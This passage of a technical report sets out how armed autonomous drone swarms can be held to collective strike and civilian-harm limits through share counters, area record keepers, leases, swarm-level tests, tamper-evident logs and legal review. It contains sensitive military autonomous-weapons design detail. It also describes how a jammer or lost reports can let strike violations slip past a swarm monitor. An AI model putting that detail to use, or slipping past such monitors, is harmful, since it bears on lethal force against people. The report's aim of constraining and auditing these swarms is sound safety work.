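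A ledger can instead let both sides continue and merge their entries later. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) cites such work, including SwarmDAG, a ledger protocol for robot swarms meant to tolerate splits. This can suit maps and measurements, but Zhu and Wang's proof applies to a limit on strikes, because no ledger can let both sides use the same unassigned engagement and still stay within the total. If each drone already holds a share and the ledger records it, both sides can keep using their own shares, but then the shares enforce the limit and the ledger only documents them.

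Even when the swarm's network is not split, agreement takes time and bandwidth because each entry in the shared record has to reach many drones before it counts. A drone with its own share can strike immediately.

### Comparing the methods

All the methods in the table are for a limit of 16 engagements. Except in the first row, the drones carry 40 munitions.

| Method | What could cause a 17th engagement | What may go unused | Messages needed | What the commander has to trust |
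|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load only 16 munitions | A loading error | Munitions on drones that crash or find no target | None | The ground crew's count |
| Fixed shares | A faulty, copied or captured drone | Shares of drones that crash or find no target | None | Every drone's counter |
| Transferable shares | The same, or a false transfer | Shares cut off by a split or lost with a drone | Only to move shares | Every drone's counter and transfer record |
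| Central approval | A drone that strikes without approval, or two authorities at once | Everything that cut-off drones could have used | A request and an approval for each strike | The authority, and every drone's obedience |
| Approval by several signers | A drone that strikes without approval, or too many captured signers | Everything in groups that cannot reach enough signers | Several signatures for each strike | More than two thirds of the signers, and every drone's obedience |
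| Ledger that needs a majority | A drone that strikes without an entry, or a captured majority | Everything in groups without a majority | Agreement among most drones for each strike | Most of the drones, and every drone's obedience |

For a swarm that expects jamming, transferable shares leave the least of the limit unused without risking exceeding it, provided that the drones' software works and stays out of enemy hands. If all the software's counters failed, the swarm could make only as many engagements as its munitions allowed, which is 40 for twenty drones carrying two munitions each.

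A sensible compromise is to load one munition on every drone and issue sixteen shares. Any drone that has not yet struck can then use a share that another drone sends it. If all the counters fail, the swarm can make at most twenty engagements, an overshoot of four instead of 24. A captured drone or a copy of a drone can release only one munition. However, a drone that has struck can only scout or relay messages for the rest of the mission, so a group that meets many targets may run out of munitions while it still has shares.

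## Limiting how many engagements fall in one area

Shares keep the swarm's total within 16 engagements, but they don't stop the drones from making all 16 on one street. The density limit in the twenty-drone example allows at most 3 engagements within any circle of 500-metre radius in any hour. Dividing this limit among the drones would waste most of it, because at most three drones could hold a fixed allowance for any given circle, and the other seventeen would have to leave every target there alone.

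Dividing a density limit by area is better, because only strikes that are close in place and time affect one another. Two strikes five kilometres apart never fall in the same circle, so a drone counting strikes in the north of a city does not need reports of strikes in the south.

### Cells and their record keepers

The commander can divide the map into square cells and give each cell an area record keeper, the drone or ground unit that holds the only valid count of engagements there. One drone may keep several cells. Each strike follows the same steps as under a central authority, except that the drone sends its request to the keeper of the cell containing the planned point of impact. The keeper checks the request against the cell's engagements in the past hour. It refuses the strike if it would exceed the limit, and otherwise records the place and time before sending approval. If the network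 splits, the split prevents a drone from striking only in cells whose keepers it cannot reach.

Civilian drone traffic already uses records of this kind. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) describes a service that lists planned flights by grid cell. Several organisations host copies, which together act as one consistent record. InterUSS, the open-source project behind the software, tests that the service refuses a flight plan that overlaps an earlier one unless the sender has proved that it knows about the earlier plan. The refusal includes the conflicting entries. The service does not cap the number of flights in a cell, and its database runs on servers, which are easier to protect than drones under fire.

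If a second swarm works in the same district, it should use the same keepers. Rios suggests that linking two separate sets of records can work but is error-prone.

### Where four cells meet

Suppose each cell is a square with one-kilometre sides and a cap of three engagements an hour. A 500-metre circle around a corner where four cells meet includes part of each cell. Each of the four keepers may approve three engagements in its part, so the circle can receive 12 in an hour, four times the limit, even though every keeper has counted correctly. Larger cells have the same problem at their corners, and with smaller cells a circle can overlap more than four cells.

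One remedy is for the keeper to count all engagements in the past hour within one kilometre of the planned point of impact, whichever cells they fell in. It approves the strike only if there were at most two.

This works because any two points in a circle with a 500-metre radius are at most one kilometre apart. If three engagements in such a circle are on record from the past hour and a fourth is requested there, the keeper will count all three as within one kilometre of it and refuse the request.

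A one-kilometre circle around a point in one cell can reach into all eight neighbouring cells, so a check may need the records of nine cells. Position errors widen the search. If drones without GPS can misplace a strike by 50 metres, two strikes may appear 100 metres further apart than they are. The keeper should then count strikes within 1,100 metres, and the cells need sides of 1,100 metres to keep the search within nine cells.

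The distance rule is stricter than necessary. Suppose earlier strikes fell 900 metres west, north and east of a new target. All three are within one kilometre of it, so the keeper refuses. But the earlier strikes are more than a kilometre from one another, so no circle with a 500-metre radius could contain more than two of the four points.

An exact test would avoid this refusal. For each group of three earlier engagements, the keeper finds the smallest circle that contains them and the new one, and refuses only if any of these circles has a radius of 500 metres or less. *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (Guitouni and Becker, 2026) uses a standard algorithm for finding such circles to place robots. With at most 15 earlier engagements there are at most 455 groups of three, which a small computer can check almost instantly. The exact test needs no more records than the distance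 rule, but a person can check the distance rule with a map and a ruler.

### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose two strikes have already fallen near a cell boundary, and drones on either side of it request strikes 200 metres apart at the same moment. The proof above fails here because each keeper reads the other's record before the other has entered its new request. Both find two engagements and approve, so four strikes land in one circle.

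The keepers must therefore settle nearby requests in one order. Before checking a request, a keeper can ask the keepers of all nine cells, including itself, to hold their records for it. Each record can be held for only one request at a time. Two requests within a kilometre of each other always need some of the same records, so the second check cannot start until the first has ended. Keepers must ask for these holds in order of cell number. Otherwise, two keepers could each wait forever for a record held for the other's request.

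Cell numbers matter because they break the symmetry between robots. According to *Neighborhood Mutual Remainder* (2019), it can be difficult or even impossible for highly symmetric robots to choose by a fixed rule which of them goes first.

Guitouni and Becker use a simpler precaution in a task with a minimum instead of a maximum, where at least one, two or three simulated robots must watch each site. Before a robot stops watching a site, it counts the others watching it, leaving out any neighbours that are also about to stop. Keepers could similarly announce each request before reading the other records, and count every pending request as a strike. The keepers might then refuse two drones when there was room for one of them to strike, but both could ask again.

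The same experiments show why drones should not simply count the strikes they hear about from neighbours. Each robot counted only the robots within its radio range. With a maximum sensing range of 40 metres, the method failed when the radio range was below 15 metres. At longer radio ranges it met every minimum, but some sites had more robots than they needed because the robots did not count distant ones. If drones missed strikes in the same way, they could exceed a maximum.

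### A sliding hour

A keeper that resets its count every hour could approve three strikes at 10:59 and three more at 11:00. If four keepers around a corner all did this and counted only the strikes in their own cells, their limits would allow 24 strikes in one circle within two minutes. Only the swarm's total limit of 16 would stop the strikes before they reached 24.

With a sliding hour, the keeper stores the time of each engagement and counts that engagement for a full hour. After strikes at 10:20, 10:40 and 10:59, the next strike nearby has to wait until 11:20.

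The keeper must also allow for the delay between approval and release. If a drone received approval at 10:00 but released its weapon at 10:20, an hour counted from the approval would end 20 minutes too early. Each approval should therefore expire, for instance two minutes after the drone sent its request. The keeper can then drop an entry one hour after the reported release, or 62 minutes after the approval if no report arrives.

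A silent drone therefore causes less trouble for a density limit than for a total limit. Its share of the total may stay blocked for the rest of the mission because nobody knows whether it has struck, but its entry in the cell's record can be removed after 62 minutes, because by then any strike it made under that approval is more than an hour old.

This works only if the drone cannot use an expired approval. Kleppmann (2016) describes a similar fault in software that uses time-limited locks. A program pauses while it holds a lock, the lock expires, and the program then resumes as if it still held the lock. The database HBase used to have this bug. A drone's release electronics should therefore contain the timer and check it at the moment of release.

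### Losing a keeper

If a keeper crashes or falls silent, its cell must close to strikes. Targets just outside the cell become off limits too, because the neighbouring keepers can no longer count everything within one kilometre. For a square cell with one-kilometre sides, the closed area in square kilometres is:

1 + 4 × 1 + π × 1² ≈ 8.1

The three terms are the areas of the cell, the strips along its four sides and the quarter-circles at its corners. Giving adjacent cells to one drone reduces the number of messages, but losing that drone closes a larger area. If it keeps a block of nine cells, losing it closes about 24 square kilometres.

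*No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) studies how automated vehicles can keep working around a small closed zone, possibly for hours. It assumes the zone covers less than 1% of the working area, whereas losing one keeper would close about 8% of a ten-by-ten-kilometre mission area. However, drones could still fly through the closed area, while the vehicles must stay out of their closed zone.

In a planned handover, the old keeper stops approving strikes and sends its record, and the new keeper starts once the record arrives. Replacing a keeper that has stopped responding is dangerous, because the old one may still be approving strikes on the other side of a network split. If the replacement starts its count from zero, each keeper can approve three strikes in the same circle, for a total of six.

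The closest precedent for area record keepers has this weakness. In *Virtual Stationary Automata for Mobile Networks* (Dolev, Gilbert and colleagues, 2005), the mobile devices in each region of a map jointly run one virtual machine and take turns as its leader. The leader attaches the machine's current state to every message it sends for the machine, so the next leader can continue from that state if the current one crashes. Later work used such virtual machines for air-traffic control and to direct robots to surround a hazardous waste spill, according to *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025).

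When the last device leaves a region, the machine fails, and when devices return, it restarts from its initial state. A strike count stored in the machine would restart at zero, even if three strikes had hit the region ten minutes earlier. Dolev and colleagues' design also assumes that messages reach every device in range within a fixed time. Under jamming, a device that enters the region and receives no message from a leader could start a second count while the first was still running.

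A cell should therefore reopen only with proof that the old keeper has stopped, which time-limited authority can provide. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed such authority in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of shared files. A command post could renew each keeper's authority every few minutes, for ten minutes at a time.

Suppose the last renewal was at 10:00. The old keeper must stop at 10:10, and its last approval expires by 10:12. What happens next depends on the records:

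- If the old keeper copied every entry to a backup before approving the strike, the backup can take over at 10:12.
- If the record is lost or incomplete, the cell must stay closed until 11:12. By then every strike that the old keeper approved is more than an hour old, and the new keeper can safely start from zero.

Both times need a few extra seconds to allow for clock errors. A late approval from the old keeper does no harm, because the drone counts the two minutes from its own request. With one-minute terms, the backup could take over at 10:03, but a minute of jamming would be enough to close a cell.

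A fence like the one that protects shared budgets works less well here. The documentation of etcd, a shared data store, describes storage that rejects a client whose token is out of date. Drones could similarly reject approvals from a replaced keeper, but a drone that has not been notified of the replacement would still accept them.

### Digital pheromones

Drones in an armed swarm could leave a repelling mark on a shared map after each strike, so that other drones search elsewhere. Such marks are called digital pheromones, after the scent marks ants use to coordinate. In *Connectivity-Aware Pheromone Mobility Model for Autonomous UAV Networks* (2022), drones leave attracting marks where they detect a possible target and repelling marks where they find none. Drones can pass marks directly to their neighbours or through a base station.

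The marks do not give an exact count of strikes, because spreading and fading both lower the level where the strikes fell. In *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019), marks in the same area add up, and part of each new mark spreads to the surroundings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) describes marks that also fade over time, with each agent seeing only those nearby.

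Suppose each strike leaves a mark of 1 that halves every 20 minutes, and a drone may strike only if its mark would bring the level to at most 3. Three strikes bring the level to 3. After 11.7 minutes it has fallen to 2, so a fourth strike is allowed and brings it back to 3. Another can follow every 11.7 minutes, so eight strikes can hit the same spot in under an hour, even if every drone always has the latest map.

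Marks that stay at full strength for an hour and then disappear would give an exact count. Drones could store them in a shared table that any drone can read and write, like the one in *Buzz* (2015), a programming language for robot swarms. But a drone with an old copy of the table could still approve its own strike too soon, as with any delayed total. Fading marks are more useful for spreading the drones out, which reduces how many requests keepers have to refuse.

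### Formal languages that count robots

A planner can also write a density limit in a formal language and let software search for routes that obey it. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, introduced languages for this purpose. In their notation, [B, 3] means that at least three robots are on bridge B. The rule that there may never be more than two is:

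□¬[B, 3]

The square means "always" and the hooked line means "not". A central computer turns such rules into equations and calculates a route for every robot before the mission. The robots then follow their routes without communicating, and the rules hold as long as the robots keep to the timetable.

In one example, ten robots crossed a grid of 100 cells under eight rules, including the one about the bridge. Another rule kept the bridge empty until robots had inspected it from both sides. In the first plan, a robot entered the bridge at the same step the inspection ended, so one late inspector would have broken the rule. The researchers then asked for a plan that tolerated robots being up to two steps out of sync with each other. In the new plan, the inspection ended at step 11 and no robot entered before step 13. Real ground robots carried out this plan and obeyed the rules.

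With the general method, producing plans that tolerate delays of two steps took about 34 times as long as producing plans that tolerate none. A faster method for identical robots took only slightly longer for 500 robots than for ten, but it cannot produce plans that tolerate delays.

Other researchers have extended these languages to chance events and to larger groups. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning method for robots that random disturbances push off course. The method guarantees a minimum probability that the robots will follow the rules. In a test with four simulated robots, the rule was that fewer than half could be in one zone until at least a third had reached another. The guaranteed probability was 100%, 61% or 34%, depending on where the robots started. Such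 guarantees suit an average limit better than a hard one.

*Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) plans for whole groups of robots, each enclosed in an ellipse or ellipsoid, so the planning time depends on the number of groups instead of the number of robots. Its upper-limit condition checks whether a group lies wholly inside a region. For a strict cap, a designer would also have to count robots in groups that straddle the boundary.

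All these languages count the robots in a place, not the strikes that a density limit restricts. A drone that strikes twice would count once, so each munition would need its own entry in the model, along with the time since its release. The planner would also need the targets in advance. The languages therefore suit a planned salvo better than a swarm that finds its targets in flight. The formula can still define the limit precisely for such a swarm, while the keepers enforce it.

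### Checking the total and the density together

Before each strike, a drone has to satisfy the per-drone rule, the two total limits and the density limit. It should start with the checks that need no messages:

1. The drone checks that the strike's expected civilian harm is at most 0.5.
2. It reserves one engagement share and enough units of expected harm.
3. It asks the keeper for approval.
4. If the keeper approves, the drone may strike until the approval expires. If the keeper refuses or no answer arrives in time, the drone frees the share and the harm units.

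A drone can safely free its share when the keeper refuses a strike, because it can confirm that it has not struck. Suppose drone 9 detects a lorry in a street where three strikes have fallen in the past half hour. The keeper refuses a fourth, so drone 9 can use its share on a target two kilometres away or give it to another drone. If drones requested a place from the keeper before getting a share, a drone without a share could hold one of the three places for 62 minutes unless it cancelled its request.

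A lost approval does not change the total, and the keeper's unused entry disappears after 62 minutes. An abandoned attack can therefore block a street temporarily, but it cannot push the swarm over either limit.

The one serious drawback of the density check is that jamming can stop the swarm even when it has used little of its total. A drone with a share could otherwise strike without sending a message, but the check requires it to reach a keeper, which may need records from eight other cells.

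A fixed allowance for each cell removes this dependence. With one-kilometre cells, the commander can close every second cell in every second row and allow one strike per hour in each of the others. A 500-metre circle overlaps at most a two-by-two block of cells, and every such block contains exactly one closed cell, so no circle can receive more than three strikes in an hour. A drone that keeps an open cell and has a share can strike there without contacting anyone.

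This closes a quarter of the ground, and if a strike misses, the swarm has to wait an hour before trying again in that cell. The swarm also can't switch to fixed allowances as soon as jamming starts, because strikes from the past hour may already have filled a circle. A keeper that loses contact has to wait until those strikes no longer count. A commander who expects heavy jamming should therefore set the allowances before launch.

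## Testing the limit and recording its use

Before a commander relies on a limit of 16 engagements, an evaluator has to establish that the swarm will stay within it when radios fail and drones crash. After the mission, an investigator has to be able to determine how many of the 16 engagements the swarm used.

### Why testing drones one by one is not enough

Twenty drones can each pass every test of their own rules and still make 40 engagements together. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with a surveillance swarm of four vehicles. To make the swarm harder to detect, the simulation limited each vehicle to transmitting 500 bytes and the whole swarm to 900. Each vehicle sent 300 bytes, so all four onboard monitors reported compliance, even though the total of 1,200 exceeded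 the swarm's limit.

The researchers then simulated 400 missions with different totals and imperfect measurements, and tried to identify those that exceeded 900 bytes. Ranking the missions by the sum of all four vehicles' measurements scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while ranking them by one vehicle's measurement scored 0.50. The second score depends on how the simulation divided the total among the vehicles. If each vehicle always sent a quarter, one measurement would be a better guide to the total. Strikes are seldom spread so evenly, because some drones find many targets and others find none.

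If the commander has given out fixed shares, single-drone tests are more useful. They can show that a drone stops when its share runs out, but not that the shares add up to 16 or that no two drones hold copies of the same share. Heng recommends naming an owner for every constraint that spans several agents. The evaluator should therefore first identify the record or list of shares that would prevent a seventeenth engagement, and then try to make it fail.

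### Five tests of the whole swarm

The tests in the table use the twenty-drone swarm with 16 transferable shares and dummy munitions.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Log of a pass | Log of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network split | Separates eight drones with 4 shares from the rest and gives them five targets | Four releases, then a refusal because no share is left | A fifth release, or one share used on both sides |
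| Delayed and repeated messages | Delivers share transfers late, twice and in the wrong order | One change of holder for each transfer number | A transfer credited twice, or a drone using a share it has given away |
| Lost drone | Cuts contact just after the release order | The share stays unresolved until proof arrives | The share becomes available again after a timeout |
| Last unit | Leaves one share and has five drones request it at once | One approval and four refusals | Two approvals for the same share |
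| Wrong harm estimates | Makes some entries in the harm map too low and removes others | No strike without an estimate, and no further strikes that would exceed 6 after a correction | A missing estimate counted as zero, or a correction that leaves the running total unchanged |

These tests can't be judged by the final total alone. If the lost drone crashed before it could strike, the swarm's total may still end at 16 even though the software wrongly reissued the drone's share. The reissue is still a failure, because in another mission the drone would have struck. Zhu and Wang therefore checked their budget records after every saved step, not only at the end.

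The evaluator should repeat the last-unit test many times with slightly different delays, because two requests may conflict only if they arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. If the software refuses all five drones, the limit holds but the swarm loses a permitted strike. The evaluator should record this as a separate defect.

A counter cannot detect that a plausible harm estimate is too low, but in a simulation the evaluator knows the true figure and can report it beside the recorded one. The cap of 16 engagements should hold even when the estimates are wrong.

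The evaluator should also combine the faults, because a jammer can split the swarm, delay messages and hide a crash at the same time. Each run needs a count that does not come from the drones' software. The crew can compare the munitions loaded with those that return, and count those on missing drones as possibly used. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' tests, the vehicles reported sending 800 bytes, which was within the limit, but an independent receiver measured 1,200.

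### What formal checking can prove

A model checker, such as Zhu and Wang's software, works through every possible order of events in a small model. If it finds no order that breaks the limit, the limit is proven to hold in that model, even in rare sequences that a flight test might never produce.

The model has to be small because the number of combinations to check grows quickly. If each of 16 shares can be in any of six states, from available to written off, there are 6¹⁶ combinations, or about 2.8 trillion, before the model includes which drone holds each share. But a model with two participants, like Zhu and Wang's, cannot reveal an error that requires three participants, such as one that occurs only when a share passes from A to B to C and back to A while an old message is still in transit. For twenty drones, designers also need a mathematical argument that holds for any number of drones,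 such as the one for the Bounded Counter.

The proof applies to the real swarm only if the flight software follows the model, saved records survive a crash, and nothing, including a manual override, can bypass the counter.

The evaluator should also test the checker, for example by putting a known error into the rules and seeing whether the checker finds it. Zhu and Wang did this with refunds after a timeout. The evaluator can also confirm that the model allows the swarm to make all 16 engagements, because rules that forbid every strike would pass any check on a maximum. Zhu and Wang also rewrote their main model in another programming language and got the same number of states. They treat this as weak evidence, since both versions could contain the same mistake in the specification.

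### How many trial missions are enough

Suppose a swarm breaks its limit in 5% of missions. The chance that it completes 59 independent missions without a violation is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. An evaluator who sees 59 clean missions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. Bagci and colleagues use the same figure for air-strike plans. In general, n clean missions support a claimed maximum rate of p if:

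(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If some violations occur, the evaluator needs more missions to support the same claim:

| Claimed maximum rate | Missions needed with no violation | With one violation | With two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A single violation of a hard limit is enough to reject the swarm, but no number of clean missions can prove that it will never exceed the limit. A swarm that breaks its limit in 1% of missions still has a 55% chance of passing the 59-mission test. The evidence that a swarm will stay within a hard limit therefore has to come mainly from its design and the formal proof, while the trials help find mistakes in them.

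The evaluator must fix the number of missions in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until 59 missions in a row are free of violations will eventually get that run, even from a swarm with a 5% violation rate. For such a swarm, it would take about 390 missions on average. If engineers change the counting software after a violation, the count has to start again. Replaying one simulated mission 59 times with identical inputs counts as one trial. The evaluator also needs a full series for each type of mission, because an average across types can hide a dangerous one.

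### Simulated missions and idle swarms

Simulated trials support claims only about the conditions in the simulator. If jamming occurs in 2% of simulated missions, a series of 59 missions has a 30% chance of including no jamming. The evaluator can run a separate series with jamming in every mission, but that provides no evidence about kinds of jamming that the simulator leaves out. Kekatos and colleagues similarly warn that their own results come from controlled simulations and do not measure accuracy in real operations.

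Flights with dummy munitions can reveal where the simulator is wrong, but researchers seldom test swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarm control, verification and task management. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% tested more than three aircraft. The same project made 140 outdoor flights in six swarm deployments, with real disturbances and lost messages. But it tested collision avoidance, which is a different problem from keeping a swarm's total effects within a limit.

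A swarm that never strikes passes every test of a maximum. Even a swarm with no working counter may stay under 16 strikes if only nine targets appear. Each test mission should therefore offer more than 16 valid targets within reach of armed drones, and tests of the harm limit should offer strikes whose estimated harm adds up to more than 6. The evaluator should report how many strikes the swarm requested, made and refused, along with the number of violations.

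### Who may change the limit

Under the twenty-drone order, only the commander who signed it may raise the limit. Operators, squad leaders and the swarm's software may request more engagements but should be unable to create shares. Similarly, in Zhu and Wang's system, only the issuer can create budget, and the AI agents that spend it cannot give themselves refunds.

A message that raises the limit should carry a unique number and name the drones that receive the new shares. Without the number, a message granting four more engagements could add eight if jamming forces the command post to send it twice. The evaluator should send one increase twice and another signed by the wrong officer, and confirm that neither the repeat nor the wrongly signed message adds any shares.

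Lowering the limit in flight is harder, because a drone that does not receive the order can still use its share. Suppose the commander wants to cut the limit from 16 to 10 and orders drones to give up six unused shares. If drones holding four of those shares confirm, the limit is 12, and the commander's screen should show 12 until the other two shares are accounted for.

### What the commander must see

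The screen should separate what the swarm has certainly used from what it may have used. If the limit is 16 and there are 11 confirmed engagements, 3 unresolved strikes and 2 unused shares, the total used is between 11 and 14. Showing only "11 of 16" would suggest that five engagements remain, when there may be only two.

A monitor must never treat a missing report as evidence that no violation occurred. Kekatos and colleagues tested an ordinary central monitor on a mission with three violations. It found all three when every report arrived, but missed one when a report was lost and two when a jammer silenced one vehicle. For each violation it missed, it reported that there was none. Their improved monitor numbers the reports, so that a gap reveals a lost one, and uses a separate clock to detect when a vehicle falls silent. It marked all three violations that the ordinary monitor had missed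 as "unknown". This works only if the loss is detectable, so a drone that strikes without creating a report could still go unnoticed.

The monitor also needs a threshold for how long a silence must last before it raises an alarm. In 300 simulated missions with irregular links, a two-second threshold caused about 2.9 false alarms per mission and a five-second threshold about 0.5. With a ten-second threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but took about nine seconds to detect jamming.

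### What the log must hold

To reconstruct the total, an investigator needs:

- the signed order and every change to the limit, with the officer's name, the time and the reason;
- every share issued, transferred, reserved, used or written off, each with its own number;
- every strike request, including refusals, with the planned point of impact, the harm estimate and the version of the harm map;
- every release order and its outcome, which may be "unknown";
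- the number of munitions each drone carried at take-off and on return.

Suppose 17 of the 20 drones return and their logs record nine releases. These 17 drones took off with 34 munitions and brought back 25, which agrees with the logs. According to the share records, the three missing drones held three unused shares between them. The swarm therefore made between 9 and 12 engagements, and the report should give that range until someone finds the missing drones.

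Each log entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one. Zhu and Wang point out that someone who controls the storage could restore an old copy of both the records and the log. Drones should therefore regularly send copies of the log to other drones or to the command post while the links work.

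### Responsibility for the total

Even a complete log may not show who was responsible for a swarm's total effects. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), an article on drone swarms in Ukraine, Burak Oktenli argues that responsibility depends on the rule a swarm uses to combine its drones' readings into one action. Engineers and commanders choose that rule before the flight, and if the design didn't require a human decision, nobody can add one afterwards.

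Oktenli describes three arrangements. In the first, every drone in a small group must meet its own targeting threshold and people confirm the strikes, so an investigator can trace each confirmation. In the second, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, so responsibility spreads across the group and no single drone's record shows whether the operation was lawful. In the third, the other drones follow a leader, which makes the decision easy to locate, but an enemy who misleads the leader also misleads the rest of the group.

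Individual confirmations are less helpful for a collective limit than this comparison suggests. Twenty operators could each confirm two strikes correctly, for a total of 40 engagements against a limit of 16. Every confirmation on record would be correct, but nobody would have been responsible for stopping at 16. Whichever arrangement the swarm uses, the order should name one person responsible for the total.

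Oktenli wants records to include whether the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what that conclusion was based on, and whether it changed before the strike. But he warns that a record can be consistent and still be based on false inputs. An enemy could distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks without creating contradictions in its logs.

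The running total of harm has the same weakness. If the harm map lists a crowded school as empty, every drone can record the harm from a strike beside it as 0.1, and all the logs will match. Investigators therefore need the source and date of each estimate, and evidence from outside the swarm, such as later imagery or hospital records.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones to be a method of warfare that needs this review. Oktenli proposes that reviewers examine how the swarm combines its decisions and where human judgement enters in each mode of operation.

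The article does not mention collective limits, but reviewers could ask:

- How many engagements could the swarm make if every counter failed?
- What does each group of drones do after a network split?
- Who judges the total harm, and when?
- Can anyone other than the commander raise the limit?
- Did the tests cover the places and the jamming that the armed force expects?

Reviewers who doubt the counters could allow the swarm over a city only with 16 munitions loaded, or require an operator to approve each strike.

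Buchan argues that a material change requires a new review. He gives the example of making a drone lighter to save fuel, which would not require one. A new counting rule or a doubling of the munitions probably would, because either could change the total force the swarm can use. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than the article requires. Because swarm software changes often, it seems sensible to repeat the swarm tests after every update and to refer any change in the counting to the lawyers.

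The review is a weak safeguard in practice. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 known to conduct reviews, usually in secret. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not methods of warfare as such. An American review would probably still cover counting software if the swarm cannot strike without it, because the software would then be an integral part of the weapon system.

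The UN expert group's non-binding draft contained more specific duties. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July version required weapons to be tested in realistic and variable environments and to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way.

### Acceptance checklist

An evaluator should accept the limit only if the answer to every question is yes:

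1. Does the order define what counts, and name the person responsible for the total?
2. Has the swarm passed all five tests, separately and in combination, with more targets than the limit allows?
3. Does a proof cover the full number of drones, and has a model checker found the errors planted in the rules?
4. Has the swarm completed the planned number of trials for each type of mission, with its strikes and refusals on record?
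5. Do the drones reject every increase that the commander has not signed?
6. Does the commander's screen display unresolved strikes and missing reports?
7. Can someone outside the design team reconstruct the total from the logs and check it against the munitions?
8. Have the lawyers reviewed the way the swarm counts, and does the order include their conditions?
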